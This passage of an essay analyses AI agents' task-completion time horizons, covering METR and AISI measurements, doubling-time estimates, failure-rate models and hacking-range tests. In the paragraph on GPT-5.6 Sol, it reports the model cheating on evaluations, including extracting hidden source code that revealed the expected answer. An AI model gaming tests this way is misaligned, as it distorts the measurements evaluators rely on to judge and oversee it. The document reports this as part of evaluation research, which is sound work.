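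According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to attempt most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. For the remaining tasks, it relies on expert estimates or on times from quality checks. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

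chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which success on this curve is 80%.

AISI does something similar with its short hacking tasks, but it focuses on the 80% horizon and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time. It put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at 16 minutes under those conditions.

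METR first described its method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which found that horizons had been doubling about every seven months. Most later estimates of the doubling time are shorter.

| Estimate | Date of estimate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 50% horizon | March 2025 | 207 days |
| Kwa and colleagues, 80% horizon | March 2025 | 204 days |
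| AISI, hacking tasks, 50% and 80% horizons | November 2025 | 8 months |
| AISI, hacking tasks, 80% horizon | February 2026 | 4.7 months |
| AISI, from METR's software data, 80% horizon | May 2026 | 4.2 months |

*The estimates from 2026 cover progress since late 2024.*

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than AISI's February trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether these results were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

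METR and AISI have both been running out of hard tasks. METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours, but Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with the task suite it used for these results. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt and GPT-5.5 solved five, so these tasks can't show at what length either model starts to fail.

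The figures above are no longer METR's newest. On 20 November 2026, METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which reports results on much longer and more open-ended tasks.

A horizon also depends on how the evaluator treats cheating. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its ReAct scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways.

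| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | – |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, which equals a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Judging by other benchmarks and the long-term trend, it thought the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

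### A half-life for agents

Time horizons let researchers ask how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human. Success would then decline exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon would be the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, so an agent that completes one day's work half the time would complete two days' work a quarter of the time.

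This is the p^n formula with minutes in place of steps. If it is correct, long tasks probably consist of many parts that must all succeed, and agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. It also gives a prediction we can check. The 80% horizon should be

ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32

times the 50% horizon. Ord had METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A LessWrong user, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, posted those for GPT-5, and METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 followed later that year.

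| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | METR's 80% horizon | Actual ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min | 0.09 |

Ord considered the first result close enough, given the noise in the data. The third is much harder to reconcile with a constant rate. METR (2026) stressed in a January note on the method's limits that the exact figures are uncertain. Its error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for models like Opus 4.5. A METR researcher later put the 80% horizon of what he thought was the same model at 42 minutes, which is still less than half the predicted length.

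In February 2026, Ord gave up the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve:

chance of success = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the scale. The chance of failure per minute is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model and mostly around 0.6. At 0.6, the 80% horizon would be about 0.15 times the 50% horizon. For humans, k was about 0.37.

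A falling failure rate would help agents complete long chains, because an agent that survived the early steps would become steadily more likely to finish. It would also make very high reliability harder to achieve on short tasks. The data provide little evidence about reliability that high, however. Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the results about equally well, but Ord notes that the curves differ by a factor of 20 on how long a task can be if the agent must succeed 99% of the time.

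### Hard tasks and easy ones

The low ratios could also arise because tasks that take people equally long may differ in how hard they are for an agent. Ord had already mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

As an invented example, suppose each task has a constant failure rate, but the agent's half-life is 30 minutes on the harder 40% of tasks and 20 hours on the other 60%. Across all tasks, its 80% horizon is about 28 minutes and its 50% horizon is about 5 hours 17 minutes. The ratio of the first to the second is 0.09, the same as for Opus 4.5. The failure rate seems to fall with task length only because the agent fails nearly all the long tasks in the harder group, so almost all its successes on long tasks come from the easier group.

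METR's data make it very plausible that tasks of similar length vary in difficulty for an agent. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance on every task, all six runs on a task would have the same result only about 3% of the time. "A 50% horizon of two hours" therefore describes many tasks the agent can reliably do, many it can't do at all, and some where the outcome is uncertain.

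Researchers disagree about how much this changes the 80% horizon. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted a model in which each task has its own difficulty and concluded that METR's 80% horizons were roughly ten times too long. Moss first argued that METR had measured success on tasks of average difficulty, but withdrew that claim after METR researchers objected that METR's curve is fitted to every task and so already reflects the mix of difficulties. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models.

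Some of the disagreement comes from uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The statistician recalled that only around five of the 30 longest tasks had been timed with real people. He had also heard that, where METR had both an estimate and a measured time, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three. Errors in the estimates flatten the curve and lower the ratio even if nothing unusual happens during a task.

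Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curve can't settle the question, however much data it rests on. If the 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon, a failure rate that stays constant or rises during a task can, combined with varied difficulty, produce exactly the same curve. All three models in the table have ratios below, at or very near that limit, so their low ratios don't prove that failure becomes less likely as a task goes on.

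Repeated runs of the same task can show whether an agent's failure rate per hour changes as tasks get longer. If the rate is constant, an agent should succeed on both of two runs of a one-hour task about as often as it succeeds on a single run of a two-hour task. If it succeeds on both more often than that, the failure rate rises with task length. Zhao applied this test to METR's public data and found no model with clear evidence of a falling rate. For each of the five strongest models in METR's older data, the results pointed to a rising rate.

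The newer data are less consistent. Three of five strong models showed a rising rate when Zhao compared only runs that METR had launched at different times, but none of ten models did on tasks that people had completed. The test also assumes that short and long tasks have the same mix of difficulties, which the data can't confirm. Zhao is the preprint's only author and states that AI assistants did much of the derivation and coding, so it would be worth having other statisticians check it.

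Even a rising rate could be due either to errors building up during a run or to long tasks containing harder problems. Zhao suggests testing the same task at several lengths to separate these explanations.

Credential chains are well suited to testing whether an agent's earlier work affects its later steps. Evaluators could start some runs at the first link and others at the twentieth, with all the earlier results supplied, and compare how often agents pass the twentieth. Agents that reach it unaided have already passed 19 links, so they should do at least as well. If they did worse, the earlier work would have to be hurting their performance, perhaps because they had forgotten context or drawn false conclusions. The published results from AISI's ranges don't include this comparison, but the checkpoints needed for it already exist.

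### What carries over to other long tasks

Credential chains produce clear results, which make them easy to score and also let the agent notice most of its failures within a few steps if it pays attention. In much other work, nobody finds out until months later that an early decision was wrong. For an agent that succeeds at 90% of steps, reducing its chance of noticing a failure from 80% to zero lowers its completion rate over 32 steps from 40% to 3%.

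Mistakes are also easy to recover from on most ranges. An agent can try a wrong password and carry on, at least when nobody is defending the network. In other work, it can't take back a misleading email to a customer, and restarting a long experiment uses more time and resources. Success on an undefended range is therefore better evidence of how an agent will do on tasks that let it retry freely than on tasks it must get right the first time.

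Kwa and colleagues read the records of failed runs and found that newer models used tools and adapted to mistakes better than older ones. The models still seemed to struggle when feedback was unclear or when they had to seek out information. METR has found that models score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests grade it. It also found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks.

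METR's November 2026 update includes tasks that need more judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Scoring an argument is a short task, so that result is weak evidence about long-horizon planning. But an agent doing research must repeatedly judge whether ideas are good, and a credential chain hardly tests that ability.

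Clear feedback doesn't guarantee success either. METR had six models compete in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, scored only on training time. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, GPT-5.5 improved the time by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. METR estimates, very roughly, that people spend about $2,500 for each percentage point, so they would get about 4% for $10,000.

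The contest differs from a credential chain in ways that may explain this. On closer checking, the apparent gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random variation, which doesn't affect a password check. The models also started from a program that people had already improved dozens of times, so the obvious improvements had been made. But on most practice networks, the designers have deliberately left a way in. Zero Energy is the main exception. The agents there had to find a route that nobody had planned, although the router error helped them.

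Agents have improved a lot on the tasks with clear answers since the 2023 pilot, which METR ran under its earlier name, ARC Evals. METR tested four agents, built on GPT-4 and an early Claude model, on 12 tasks. All four could search a computer's files for a password, but they completed only the easiest of the other tasks. One agent wrongly decided its login details for a phone service were invalid. Another lost track of its credentials while browsing a website. When agents passed work on to copies of themselves, they often left out the credentials the copies needed.

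Kinniment and colleagues warned in 2023 that their results could not rule out much more capable agents in the near future. Three years later, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run on Zero Energy. To do that, it must have kept track of its findings over many hours, or been able to find them again, and it must have recovered from failed attempts. Both skills should help with other long tasks, but an agent that has them could still choose a research question that isn't worth pursuing.
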